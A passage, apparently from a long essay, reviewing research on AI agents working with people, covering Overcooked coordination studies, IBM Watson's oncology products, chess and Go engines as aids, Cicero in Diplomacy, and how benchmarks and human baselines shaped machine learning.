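A simpler game shows why training in varied surroundings may not be enough. Two players search for food and score only if they go to the same one of two goals. Self-play agents trained with many goal positions coped well with new positions. But when both the positions and the partner were new, these agents scored about half as much as the combined method.

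In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported a study in which 73 people each played in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Every participant played one game of 200 time steps with each of six agents: the combined method, self-play in varied kitchens, fictitious co-play and three other methods designed for unfamiliar partners. The combined method scored significantly higher than the others. Participants also rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way.

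The combined method had never trained in either kitchen, while fictitious co-play and the three similar methods had trained separately in each. This makes its lead more impressive, but the reason for the lead is less clear. On one measure of how differently the training partners behaved, its pool scored 0.30 and a rival's scored 0.43, so greater variety among partners can't be the whole explanation. People also never played with a version that lacked the prediction task, so the study doesn't show how much that task contributed to the lead. None of the six agents came from plain self-play in a single kitchen, so the study adds no evidence on how such agents do with people.

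Results from the standard kitchens don't always carry over to new ones. When Zhang and colleagues tested pairs of separately trained agents in another 100 generated kitchens, the methods trained in a single kitchen failed and the combined method did best. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) describes a training programme that chose practice kitchens according to the team's score. In all five standard kitchens, agents trained this way did better with a human proxy than agents whose practice kitchens were chosen by regret, meaning how far the team fell short of its potential.

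Another method gets some of the same variety without altering the kitchen. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) penalised training partners for getting close to certain situations, such as standing in a particular spot, so the partners had to find other ways of making soup. The new agent practised with them and with copies of itself. In a study with 40 people, the agent scored higher in all five kitchens than all the agents it was compared with. It trained for 30 million time steps, compared with 3 billion for self-play in varied kitchens. Zhang and colleagues also found their own method best, but neither group tested the other's.

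### How much cooperation the kitchens require

Kang and colleagues left Asymmetric Advantages out of their main comparison because most methods do well there with unfamiliar partners. The scores they report for the other four kitchens differ widely. In each cell below, the first number is the agent's average score with a copy of itself, and the second is its score with separately trained versions.

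| Method | Cramped Room | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 253 / 187 | 287 / 41 | 158 / 32 | 200 / 10 |
| Fictitious co-play | 224 / 227 | 159 / 166 | 103 / 107 | 128 / 140 |
| Self-play in varied kitchens | 221 / 219 | 203 / 175 | 82 / 52 | 112 / 81 |
| State blocking | 257 / 256 | 333 / 316 | 246 / 168 | 193 / 160 |

Agents trained by plain self-play kept about three-quarters of their score with unfamiliar partners in Cramped Room but only a twentieth in Forced Coordination. A good result in Cramped Room is therefore weak evidence that an agent can cooperate. In the table, agents trained with state blocking also scored higher than those trained with fictitious co-play, both with their own copies and with others, so agents don't have to give up performance with their own copies to work well with others.

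Carroll and colleagues decided which human games to discard by roughly estimating what one person could score alone. For games three times the usual length, their cut-offs were 280 points in Asymmetric Advantages, 220 in Cramped Room, 180 in Counter Circuit and 150 in Coordination Ring. They also set a cut-off of 160 for Forced Coordination, where nobody can serve soup alone, so the estimates are imprecise. But they fit the other evidence that two of the kitchens are fairly easy for one cook.

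In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) had people play 20 games in Cramped Room, either with a self-play agent or with another person. Pairs of people improved steadily, while the scores of people playing with the agent barely changed. McDonald and Gonzalez think this is because the agent could do most of the work itself, which would hide any improvement by its partner. A team score in Cramped Room may therefore measure how well the agent cooks more than how well it cooperates. The experiment was small, with 23 people playing with the agent and 18 human pairs, and was run mainly to demonstrate the researchers' software.

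Tobias Gessler and colleagues released OvercookedV2 in 2025. It is more complex than the original and hides some of the game from the players. This makes it more like Hanabi, because players who can't see everything may need to work out what their partners know. In that case, having a better view or cooking faster isn't enough. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* names OvercookedV2 as a next step but uses only the original game.

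*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes another harder version, with two recipes, three cooking stations, time limits on orders and bonuses for quick delivery. The agent compares its partner's moves with those of several types of player and changes its strategy to suit the closest match, which matters because people can change their approach halfway through a game.

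### How often people take part

Zhang and colleagues report that more than 700 papers use Overcooked to study coordination with unfamiliar partners, but they don't say how many of these include human players. In 2021, Strouse and colleagues wrote that researchers had rarely tested high-performing agents with people, particularly outside competitive games.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, complained that earlier human experiments mostly measured scores and paid little attention to what people wanted. They asked 130 participants whether they understood the agent's intentions, how much it contributed and how well the team worked together. The participants preferred the paper's new agent, whose training emphasized partners it coordinated poorly with.

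Almost all of this research pairs one person with one agent. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) ran what they believe is the first Overcooked study with two people and one agent on each team, using 30 participants. They also found that agents rewarded directly for handing things over might pass items back and forth without making more soup.

To test an AI with people, researchers need ethical approval, a game that works in a web browser and a way to match players. McDonald and Gonzalez say that researchers often have to build this software from scratch. Paying participants seems to be a smaller obstacle, since Strouse and colleagues paid an average of $10.74 per person, or about $1,200 in total. As with Hanabi, simulation is also much faster than play with people. In the 2021 study people played at five time steps a second, whereas McDonald and Gonzalez's software can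 simulate 5.6 million a second on one graphics card.

### One model controlling both cooks

A single decision-maker can play a cooperative game. In October 2026, *DuoCook* (Jiao, Regmi and colleagues) introduced a benchmark in which one AI model controls both cooks. It has 20 kitchens, some with moving floors or counters, shared equipment or separate rooms. The game pauses while the model chooses an action for each cook in turn. For each choice, the model receives a picture of the kitchen and a description of what the other cook is doing and where that cook is heading.

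Each kitchen has four orders. A correct delivery earns 20 points plus a tip for speed. Jiao and colleagues compared five models with a simple hand-written program that had the exact location of all the equipment.

| Controller | Average score | Orders completed | Kitchens with at least one correct delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 35.1 | 35.0% | 18 of 20 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 28.6 | 28.8% | 16 of 20 |
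| Hand-written program | 20.2 | 21.3% | 14 of 20 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 12.8 | 12.5% | 8 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.2 | 8.8% | 5 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 7.8 | 7.5% | 6 of 20 |

The models played each kitchen only once under these conditions, with their reasoning set to low effort, so small differences mean little. Many of their errors were unrelated to teamwork. Between 15 and 50 per cent of their commands were impossible or aimed at the wrong place.

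GPT-6 Astra completed 58 per cent of the orders in the three kitchens with separate rooms, compared with 35 per cent overall. Neither cook can complete a dish alone in these kitchens, so they have to hand things over. But one model controls both cooks, so it doesn't have to work out what somebody else intends or adjust to their habits. The score therefore measures how well a single model plans and reads pictures. Jiao and colleagues state that DuoCook doesn't test whether a model can understand an independent partner.

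The 2019 experiments included a program that calculated a nearly optimal plan for both cooks. In the two kitchens where Carroll and colleagues could run it, it scored higher when paired with a copy of itself than the self-play agents did when paired with copies of themselves. Its score fell sharply when it was paired with the human proxy, largely because its plans relied on a partner who always moved as efficiently as possible.

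## What happened when contest winners worked with people

Most of the Overcooked agents came from research on cooperation. Several systems that researchers built to win contests have also worked with people, but the results varied widely. IBM's Watson won *Jeopardy!* and then failed commercially as an adviser to cancer doctors. Chess engines, Go programs and two video-game systems were useful to people as a by-product of training to win. Two other tasks, supporting a much weaker chess partner and negotiating in the board game Diplomacy, required methods that took human play into account.

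### Watson goes to hospital

*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, 2010), a set of slides by the project's leader, listed healthcare among the customers' fields before the show. But a *Jeopardy!* question usually asks for a single fact. Watson ran hundreds of algorithms to find possible answers in stored encyclopedias, dictionaries and books, and to score the evidence for each. According to IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion*, Watson pressed the buzzer only if its confidence was high enough, and the whole process took about three seconds.

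Staying silent when unsure is a good tactic in a quiz where wrong answers cost money, but doctors can't skip difficult patients. Popular Science's *IBM's Watson Makes the Move From Answering Trivia Questions* (2011) pointed out that 80 per cent confidence was enough for Watson to risk money on an answer, but a diagnosis with the same confidence would leave a one in five chance that the patient had something else. The medical version therefore listed several possible diagnoses with a probability for each.

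The answers to medical questions are also harder to look up. *WatsonPaths* (Lally, Bagchi and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 32-year-old woman with diabetes, failing kidneys and a low haemoglobin count. To explain her condition, a system has to recognise that she has anaemia and connect it to a hormone the kidneys produce. No single document is likely to contain all of this. The system it describes, also called WatsonPaths, split a case into separate findings, used Watson to find possible causes of each and combined the answers in a network of probabilities. The IBM team tested it on multiple-choice practice questions for medical exams.

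| System | Correct on all 500 questions | Correct on the 156 diagnosis questions |
|---|---|---|
| Simple text search | 30.6% | 41.0% |
| Watson, adapted for medicine | 42.0% | 53.8% |
| WatsonPaths | 48.0% | 64.1% |

Guessing would have scored about 20 per cent on the full set. The quiz technology was therefore of some use in medicine, but Watson was far less dominant there than it had been on television. Lally and colleagues expected a person working with WatsonPaths to solve harder problems than either could separately, but these scores were for the system working alone.

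In October 2013, IBM and MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston presented a program that would interpret patient records and medical literature to help doctors choose treatments (The Texas Tribune, 2013). MD Anderson spent $62.1 million on the project before abandoning it, according to *Lynda Chin's abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn't follow standard procedures* (Goldberg and Ong, 2017). Almost $40 million of this went to IBM and more than $21 million to the consultancy PwC, the magazine CIO reported.

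The spending is little evidence of how good the advice was. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold*, the University of Texas auditors examined how MD Anderson had managed the project, not whether the program worked, and IBM called the pilot a success. But the project's leader, Lynda Chin, described serious technical problems to the medical news site STAT. Watson had trouble with the abbreviations, mistakes and varied writing styles in medical records, and Chin's team could not get data on enough patients to find out which treatments suited which groups.

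IBM developed its main cancer product, Watson for Oncology, as a separate system with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. STAT investigated the product in 2017, and Scientific American republished the article as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient for Watson products. For each patient, Watson for Oncology showed recommended treatments in green, alternatives in orange and treatments to avoid in red.

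STAT found that these recommendations came from a couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, who told the system how they would treat particular kinds of patient. Watson also searched the literature for relevant articles, but these did not determine the advice and could even conflict with it. Taewoo Kang, a South Korean breast cancer surgeon, sometimes saw Watson recommend a drug he normally used only after cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. His patient's cancer had not spread, but the supporting study was about patients whose cancer had.

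Watson for Oncology is a poor test of whether skill at a quiz carries over to medicine. Watson had won *Jeopardy!* by finding answers in a large body of text, but this ability was only secondary in the cancer product.

### Was the advice any good?

Most evaluations measured how often Watson agreed with doctors. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled studies from China, India and South Korea. The doctors' choice was among Watson's green or orange options in 81.5 per cent of 1,807 cases, and among the green options alone in 52.7 per cent of 2,463 cases. At one Danish hospital, agreement was about 33 per cent, and the hospital decided not to buy the system.

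Agreement with doctors is an odd way to judge an adviser, because an adviser that always agrees never improves a decision, and the agreement rate doesn't show who was right when the two disagree. Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021) addressed the second problem in *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*. At Bumrungrad International Hospital in Thailand, they compared the treatments doctors had chosen with those Watson recommended, which it marked green. Where the two differed, a panel of cancer specialists judged both without knowing which was which.

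| Verdict | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Identical, or both acceptable | 219 |
| Only the hospital's treatment acceptable | 47 |
| Only Watson's treatment acceptable | 19 |
| Neither acceptable | 28 |

Watson's treatment option was unacceptable in 75 of the 313 pairs (24 per cent), compared with 47 (15 per cent) for the hospital's doctors. But if the doctors had seen both options and always picked an acceptable one when available, only 28 treatments (9 per cent) would have been unacceptable. A system that makes worse choices than its user can therefore still help, provided the user can tell when it is right.

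The study doesn't show whether doctors could have done that, because they chose the treatments without seeing Watson's advice. The panel defined "acceptable" as complying with the hospital's own practices, which probably favoured its doctors. Several of the study's authors worked for IBM, which could have biased it in Watson's favour.

Watson may have been most valuable where there was no specialist to compare it with. At a Mongolian hospital with no cancer specialists, doctors followed its suggestions nearly 100 per cent of the time. Nan Chen, who ran the Watson programme at Bumrungrad, told STAT that the system was incredibly beneficial there, but Chen's company was the hospital's majority owner. The doctors' compliance also doesn't show that patients did better. When STAT published its investigation, IBM had not completed any study of the system's effects on doctors or patients.

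In 2018 STAT obtained internal IBM documents describing "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". Morris (2018) noted in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* that no patients had been harmed and that, according to the documents, the problem came from training Watson on hypothetical cases instead of real patients' data. IBM disputed the account and said its cancer and genomics products had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients.

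By then, more than a dozen partners and clients had stopped or cut back their cancer projects with Watson, according to the trade magazine MM+M. In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell healthcare data and analytics assets from its Watson Health division to the investment firm Francisco Partners. The reported price was more than $1 billion, and the deal left out the core Watson technology (Ridley, *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*). The division had annual revenue of about $1 billion but was reportedly losing money (SiliconANGLE, *IBM sells assets from Watson Health business to Francisco Partners*, 2022).

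Two medical advice systems, neither of which came out of a contest with a champion, had run into similar trouble long before Watson, which suggests that the quiz was not the only cause. Lally and colleagues describe a 1970s program for diagnosing abdominal pain that did about as well as experienced doctors at the Leeds hospital where its developers worked, but adapted poorly to other hospitals. Another early system, Internist-1, acted as an expert consultant, which most doctors did not find useful. Its medical knowledge later became the basis of an electronic reference work.

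The quiz probably did more damage by raising expectations. Peter Greulich, a former IBM brand manager, told STAT that the company had not restrained its marketing or controlled how it built the product. A less famous system might have had more time to improve before hospitals around the world were paying for it.

### Chess players with engines

Chess engines have been far more successful as assistants. Kasparov began experimenting with them soon after he lost to Deep Blue. In 1998 he played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with both players allowed to consult a computer. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In a 2010 essay, *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov wrote that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. The engine seems to have helped the weaker tactician more, though six games is a small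 sample.

The most famous result came from a 2005 "freestyle" chess tournament on the website Playchess, which was open to any combination of people and computers. Several grandmasters entered with their own engines. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three computers at once. Kasparov credited their skill at directing the machines' analysis, and concluded that weak players with a good method could beat strong players with a worse one.

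Nobody had trained these engines to assist people, but an engine built to win can also show several candidate moves with a score for each, and a person can play out a line on the board and ask for a new assessment. The amateurs could therefore compare the engines' assessments and decide which positions deserved more time. We can't tell from one tournament how much this method helped, as opposed to luck or the extra computers, but the tournament shows that a strong engine built to play alone can be useful to people without being trained to assist them.

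It is less clear whether a person still improves an engine's play. Kevin Kelly reported in *Wired* in 2014 that teams of humans and engines won 53 games in a freestyle tournament that year, against 42 for engines playing alone. These totals don't account for any differences in hardware or number of games played, and engines have become much stronger since then.

Correspondence chess offers more recent evidence. Players have days to consider each move, and the international federation lets them consult engines. Almost all the games in recent world championship finals have been draws. A person might still make a difference by choosing which lines to explore, but when both sides have strong engines, this can rarely affect the result. A match between an engine and the same engine with a human operator, on equal hardware and with equal time, would be more informative.

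### Agents as teammates

Team video games provide a more direct test, since the person and the machine each control a player. In *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning* (2019), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents to play Capture the Flag in a version of the shooter *Quake III Arena*. Each team of two tries to take the other team's flag back to its own base. The researchers trained 30 agents together, giving them different teammates and opponents from the group and a new map for each game.

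They then held a tournament in which 40 people and the agents played in mixed combinations. People rated the agents as more collaborative than human teammates. No pair of people beat a pair of agents, but a person with an agent as a teammate did so about 5 per cent of the time. Playing with an agent thus gave people a small chance of winning, but replacing one of two agents with a person made a team much weaker.

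The agents had trained only with one another, so their ability to help people was a by-product of that training. Playing with varied teammates may have prepared them to work with people, as it later did for agents in Overcooked. The game may also require less coordination than some Overcooked kitchens, because a skilled player can capture a flag alone.

OpenAI Five had trained only with copies of itself as teammates, but in April 2019 OpenAI demonstrated a cooperative mode in which people controlled some of the heroes and the system controlled the rest. The company said it was surprised by how well this worked. It had considered a cooperative match the year before but assumed the system would need special training for it.

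OpenAI reported that testers felt supported by OpenAI Five, learned from it and enjoyed the games. These impressions are encouraging, but OpenAI's announcement included no comparison with the same people playing alongside human teammates. The system's record against the public doesn't provide that comparison either, because it controlled the whole team in those games.

### Learning from the winner

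A machine can also help people by showing them how to play better. Professional Go players could study AlphaGo's published games after 2016, and strong open-source programs later let them analyse their own. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, looked for signs of improvement in 5.8 million moves professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to estimate how each move changed the player's chance of winning compared with the move the program would have chosen.

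Professional Go players played significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. They also departed from recorded play more often, and their new moves were better than new moves had been before the programs. This suggests that they learned something beyond a few of AlphaGo's usual openings.

Since a program measured the improvement, it partly means that people were playing more like programs. Playing like a program is a reasonable standard in Go, where programs are much stronger than any professional. A comparison over time can't rule out other causes, but the timing makes AI a likely explanation. People benefited even though the systems were trained to win a zero-sum game and had no model of what a student knows or finds difficult.

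DeepMind researchers later tried to teach such knowledge deliberately. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that corresponded to chess concepts. They kept only the patterns that were unusual in human play and that another program could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters tried to solve positions illustrating these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions of the same kind.

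All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the new positions than they had at first. This shows that people can learn some of the system's knowledge, but with so few participants, it doesn't show how reliably they can learn it or whether it helps them win games. The researchers didn't have to retrain AlphaZero, but they did have to work out what to teach and find suitable examples, which winning at chess had never required.

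### Chess programs for a weaker partner

A strong move can be bad advice because people often play what an engine recommends and then can't find the right continuation, as Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) point out in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*. They wanted a program that plays well but leaves positions a weaker player can handle.

They used Maia to represent the weaker player. Maia is a family of chess programs that predict people's moves instead of searching for the best ones. Each version learned from tens of millions of games played on the website Lichess by people at a particular level. The weakest imitates players rated about 1100, who are better than roughly 20 per cent of the site's users. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced Maia in 2020, it predicted about half of people's moves, more than conventional engines did, even weakened ones.

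Hamade and colleagues tested partners in two versions of chess. In the tag-team version, a strong program and Maia share one side, and a coin toss before each move decides which one plays it, without consulting the other. In "hand and brain", which people also play, the strong program is the brain and names a type of piece, such as a knight, and Maia is the hand and chooses the move. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he is the brain, he often picks a weaker option because it suits his partner.

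One of their programs follows the same principle. It chooses the piece type p that maximises

Σₘ P(m | p) × w(m),

where P(m | p) is the probability that Maia will play move m after hearing p, and w(m) is the chance of winning after that move. Suppose the best knight move would give an 80 per cent chance of winning, but Maia finds it only 30 per cent of the time and otherwise plays a knight move that gives 40 per cent. Naming the knight is then worth 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 40 = 52 per cent. If every likely bishop move gives 60 per cent, the program should name the bishop, even though the best move on the board is with the knight.

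Hamade and colleagues built three kinds of partner for Maia. One looked a short way ahead while allowing for what Maia might do. Another searched through future positions using only Maia's evaluations. They made the third by further training Leela, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, in games where it teamed up with Maia against ordinary Leela and another copy of Maia.

All three kinds of partner beat Leela's team in both versions of the game. The look-ahead program did best at tag-team chess, with about 66 per cent of the points, and the search based on Maia did best at hand and brain, with 60 per cent. In ordinary chess against Leela, these two programs scored only 14 per cent and 0.5 per cent. Supporting a weak partner therefore clearly took a different ability from winning alone. Being weak was not enough to make a program a good partner, however, because Maia was not a successful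 senior partner for another copy of itself.

In the tag-team games, the look-ahead program's own moves lowered its side's chance of winning by an average of 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's moves. But its Maia partner lost only 3.37 points per move, while Leela's lost 4.21, which more than made up for the difference. The program also gained by leading the opposing Maia into mistakes, which helps win games but doesn't assist its partner.

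These results are strong evidence that the aim of training matters, though they come from games without people. The programs also had an advantage that Carroll and colleagues had ruled out in Overcooked, because they played with the same Maia they had planned for. A real person might follow up on moves in ways Maia doesn't predict.

### Winning at Diplomacy

The game Diplomacy combines contest and cooperation, because a player usually needs allies to get ahead but wins at their expense. Seven players each control a European power before the First World War and try to capture territory. They negotiate before each turn, then submit their moves at the same time, and nobody has to keep their promises.

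Self-play had problems in Diplomacy even without negotiation. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin and colleagues at Facebook trained a system that became superhuman at a two-player version without using human games. In the seven-player game, the same approach produced play that was incompatible with that of agents trained on human data. The same problem had appeared on a small scale in the lever game.

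Their later system, Cicero, therefore learned from human games as well as from self-play. It predicted what people would do, used those predictions to plan moves that stayed fairly close to human play, and used a language model to write messages that fitted the plan. In 2022 Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who played more than one game.

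Cicero's league score didn't show how much its conversations contributed to its success, even though the contest seemed to reward cooperation. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate negotiation from strategy. They ran 24 games in which two to four people played and copies of Cicero took the remaining places. Cicero held 99 of the 168 places and won 20 games, compared with about 14 expected if all players had been equally good. For each of the seven countries, Cicero also finished with more territory on average than people did.

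In a separate set of 180 games, all seven players were copies of Cicero, and three could send messages. Wongkamjan and colleagues compared Cicero's normal messages with messages containing only the planned moves and with random messages from old games. The best condition added only about 0.2 territories over random messages, a difference that could easily have been chance. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 territories. Because copies of Cicero plan in the same way, they may depend less on messages than people do, so this experiment probably understates the value of communication in human games.

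The games with people provide better evidence on that point. Before each round of negotiation, players recorded the moves they intended to make. Wongkamjan and colleagues counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if the other player then made a suggested move that they had not originally planned. People succeeded in 21.1 per cent of their attempts to persuade other people, and Cicero in 10.9 per cent. Both made such attempts in roughly 8 per cent of their messages.

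People also trusted Cicero less, suspecting a lie in 14.4 per cent of its messages but in only 7.1 per cent of those from other people. But Cicero broke its commitments to people about half as often as people broke theirs to one another, by the researchers' automatic measure. The measure is crude, since only about half of the cases it flagged were really broken commitments. Unlike players in the 2022 league, these players had been told that they would face a machine, which may have made them more suspicious. By their own account, they also lied more often to Cicero, in about 5 per cent of their messages to it compared with 2 per cent of their messages to other people.

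## How leaderboards kept the human as the score to beat

Cicero's league, like the matches before it, needed people to play. Machine learning researchers mostly measure progress with tests that anyone can run at any time. They usually compare their system's score with that of another group's system, and sometimes with a human score that was recorded once and reused.

### From the match to the standing test

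*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) lists four parts of a benchmark: a prediction problem, a dataset split into a training set and an evaluation set, a scoring rule and a public leaderboard. In MNIST, which dates from the 1990s, the problem is to identify a handwritten digit in a small grey image. The score is the share of evaluation images that a program labels correctly. The best programs now reach about 99.87 per cent, so the test no longer separates good methods from better ones.

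For a program f and an evaluation set of n examples, the average error is

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where yᵢ is the correct answer for example xᵢ and ℓ is the penalty for the program's answer. This is a good estimate of the error on new examples if n is large, if the examples are independent random draws from the same source as the new ones, and if nobody used them to build the program. Any broader conclusion, such as that a program good at one set of photographs is good at recognising images in general, needs further assumptions. The formula also has no term for a person who uses the answer.

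*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces the practice to DARPA. J. C. R. Licklider, an advocate of human-computer partnership, ran the agency's computing programme in the early 1960s. His motto was "Fund people, not projects!", and elite laboratories received millions of dollars with few conditions. Programme managers often couldn't assess the work themselves and judged it partly by how nervous the speakers looked.

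In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager at DARPA, proposed a competition in speech recognition. Teams would transcribe recordings they hadn't heard before, whoever got the most words right would win the grant, and everyone would have to share their methods. In the first round, in 1987, a statistical system from the company BBN narrowly beat a rule-based one from Carnegie Mellon. BBN's system won decisively the next year against more competitors. Linguists had dismissed the statistical approach as "dumb engineering", and years of argument had not settled which approach was better.

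The standing test of speech recognition didn't begin as an attempt to beat people. No human champion took part, and speech recognition is useful to people. DARPA also backed translation and information retrieval for their military and commercial value. But the judges counted correct words and didn't check whether a transcript helped anyone do their job.

### The human baseline

ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs, made the human score prominent. Its annual competition ran from 2010 to 2017. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won by more than ten percentage points, and most of the field soon switched to neural networks.

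The human baseline for ImageNet came mainly from one person, Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2015), he practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 more. He was allowed five guesses per image, as the programs were, and got 5.1 per cent wrong. A second person, who had practised less, got 12 per cent wrong on a smaller sample. Much of the test required specialist knowledge, since the 1,000 categories include about 120 breeds of dog. In February 2015 Microsoft researchers reported an error rate of 4.94 per cent and announced that they had surpassed human-level performance.

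Language leaderboards also used a human score as the mark to beat. GLUE, a set of nine tasks from 2018, had a human baseline of 87.1. Nangia and Bowman obtained it by giving crowd workers 20 practice examples per task and taking the majority answer of five people. Systems passed it in mid-2019, a little over a year after GLUE appeared. GLUE's successor, *SuperGLUE* (2019), has eight tasks chosen for the gap between human and machine scores. Systems based on BERT, Google's language model of the time, trailed people by nearly 20 points at first, but the best systems passed the human baseline by early 2021.

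When machines caught up, researchers looked for tasks where people were still ahead, much as IBM had gone from chess to *Jeopardy!* This was sensible because a test on which every system scores near the top can't distinguish between them. But researchers who choose tasks this way pick only those that people do well alone and machines do badly alone, so they miss tasks that neither can do alone but that the two might manage together.

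However, human baselines are less common than their fame suggests. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 101 reports that introduced benchmarks for answering questions about images. Fifty-two gave no human baseline, so readers could compare systems only with one another.

### How a ranking directs work

DARPA tied funding directly to rankings by giving the grant to the winner. Later, according to Koch and Peterson, a state-of-the-art score gradually became necessary, though not sufficient, for acceptance at the main machine learning conferences. Papers had often included learning curves, which plot accuracy against the number of training examples and so show which methods learn well from little data. Tables of final scores largely replaced these curves.

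A researcher who needs publications to get a job has good reason to make a small improvement to the current leading model. An Apple scientist told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing power guarantees at least some improvement, whereas breakthroughs are unpredictable. Companies also recruited the people behind the winning approach. Google hired Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's creators, and Facebook hired Yann LeCun, another neural network pioneer, in 2013. Koch and Peterson didn't measure how much a leaderboard position improves someone's job prospects, though, so the evidence that it helps people get hired comes from examples and interviews.

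A leaderboard ranks one system first even when its gain over the others is very small. *Position* (2026), an essay arguing that machine learning should value ideas over scores, cites evidence that changing the random starting point of training can shift a score by more than a reported improvement.

Scores matter outside research too. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critiques, cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing for a high score on one test, ARC-AGI. It also notes that the EU's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

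The most direct influence is on training itself. Let r(x, y) be 1 if a program can confirm that answer y to question x is correct, because the number matches the key or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. A developer can then train a model to

maximise the average of r(x, y)

over millions of attempts, with nobody present. DeepSeek used rewards of this kind for mathematics and code when it trained R1. If the aim is to help a person h, the result also depends on what that person does with the answer, so the reward becomes r(x, y, h) and every attempt takes up somebody's time. The same difference in cost drew Hanabi researchers towards self-play.

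The tests that companies advertise lean heavily towards subjects that are easy to check. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) collected the benchmarks in 139 model announcements from 2025. It classifies ten of the 15 most popular as involving mathematics and three as involving coding. Rankings don't fully explain this pattern, because answers that a program can check are convenient for training whether or not anyone publishes a leaderboard.

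### Evidence that benchmarks narrowed the field

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarking helped turn AI into a "monoculture" devoted to building ever-larger neural networks. They interviewed 45 people, including the officials who introduced the DARPA competitions, and searched 90,000 papers published in 14 leading venues from 1993 to 2018 for keywords associated with five approaches to AI. Work on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, surged in 2013. The rate of publication on the other approaches stayed roughly level, so their share of a fast-growing field fell.

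This shows that the field narrowed, but not that benchmarks caused the narrowing. Koch and Peterson don't compare AI with a similar field that had no benchmarks, and they give considerable weight to other causes. Graphics processors and large datasets favoured neural networks, and the companies that owned the most data and computers spent more on AI research than the government did. Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion on it in 2022, while the US government spent a little over $6 billion.

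For about 25 years after the first DARPA contest, researchers ranked systems by accuracy while decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian models and neural networks all flourished. Benchmarks seem to have narrowed the field to one method only once that method could turn more computing power into higher scores. Similarly, chess programs that searched exhaustively rose in the ratings as computers got faster.

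Benchmark results could also win support for an unpopular idea. Andrew Gordon Wilson, one of the researchers interviewed in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), recalls that deep learning carried a stigma until striking results on a familiar benchmark began to change minds. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* accepts much of the case against benchmarks, yet calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians would have locked the evaluation sets away, but machine learning researchers put them online for anyone to reuse, and the field still progressed.

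The monoculture that Koch and Peterson describe is one of methods. François Chollet, who created the neural network software Keras, told them "we're not doing science here. We're doing engineering". Jonathan Schaeffer had said almost the same thing about computer chess in 1991. Neither was complaining that the field neglected tools to assist people, and a large neural network can be used either to help a person or to replace one.

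Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured a different kind of narrowing, in the datasets that researchers used. They took their data from Papers With Code, a public catalogue, and calculated a Gini coefficient for each of 133 research tasks, such as face recognition. Economists use the same measure for inequality of income. If researchers used dataset i a total of xᵢ times, and there are n datasets, then

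G = [n/(n − 1)] × Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n Σⱼ xⱼ).

A coefficient of 0 means that researchers used all the datasets equally, and 1 means that they used only one. Four datasets used 24, 10, 4 and 2 times give 0.60, the median for a task by 2020. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. The trend was weaker for language tasks, and its direction there depended on the statistical model.

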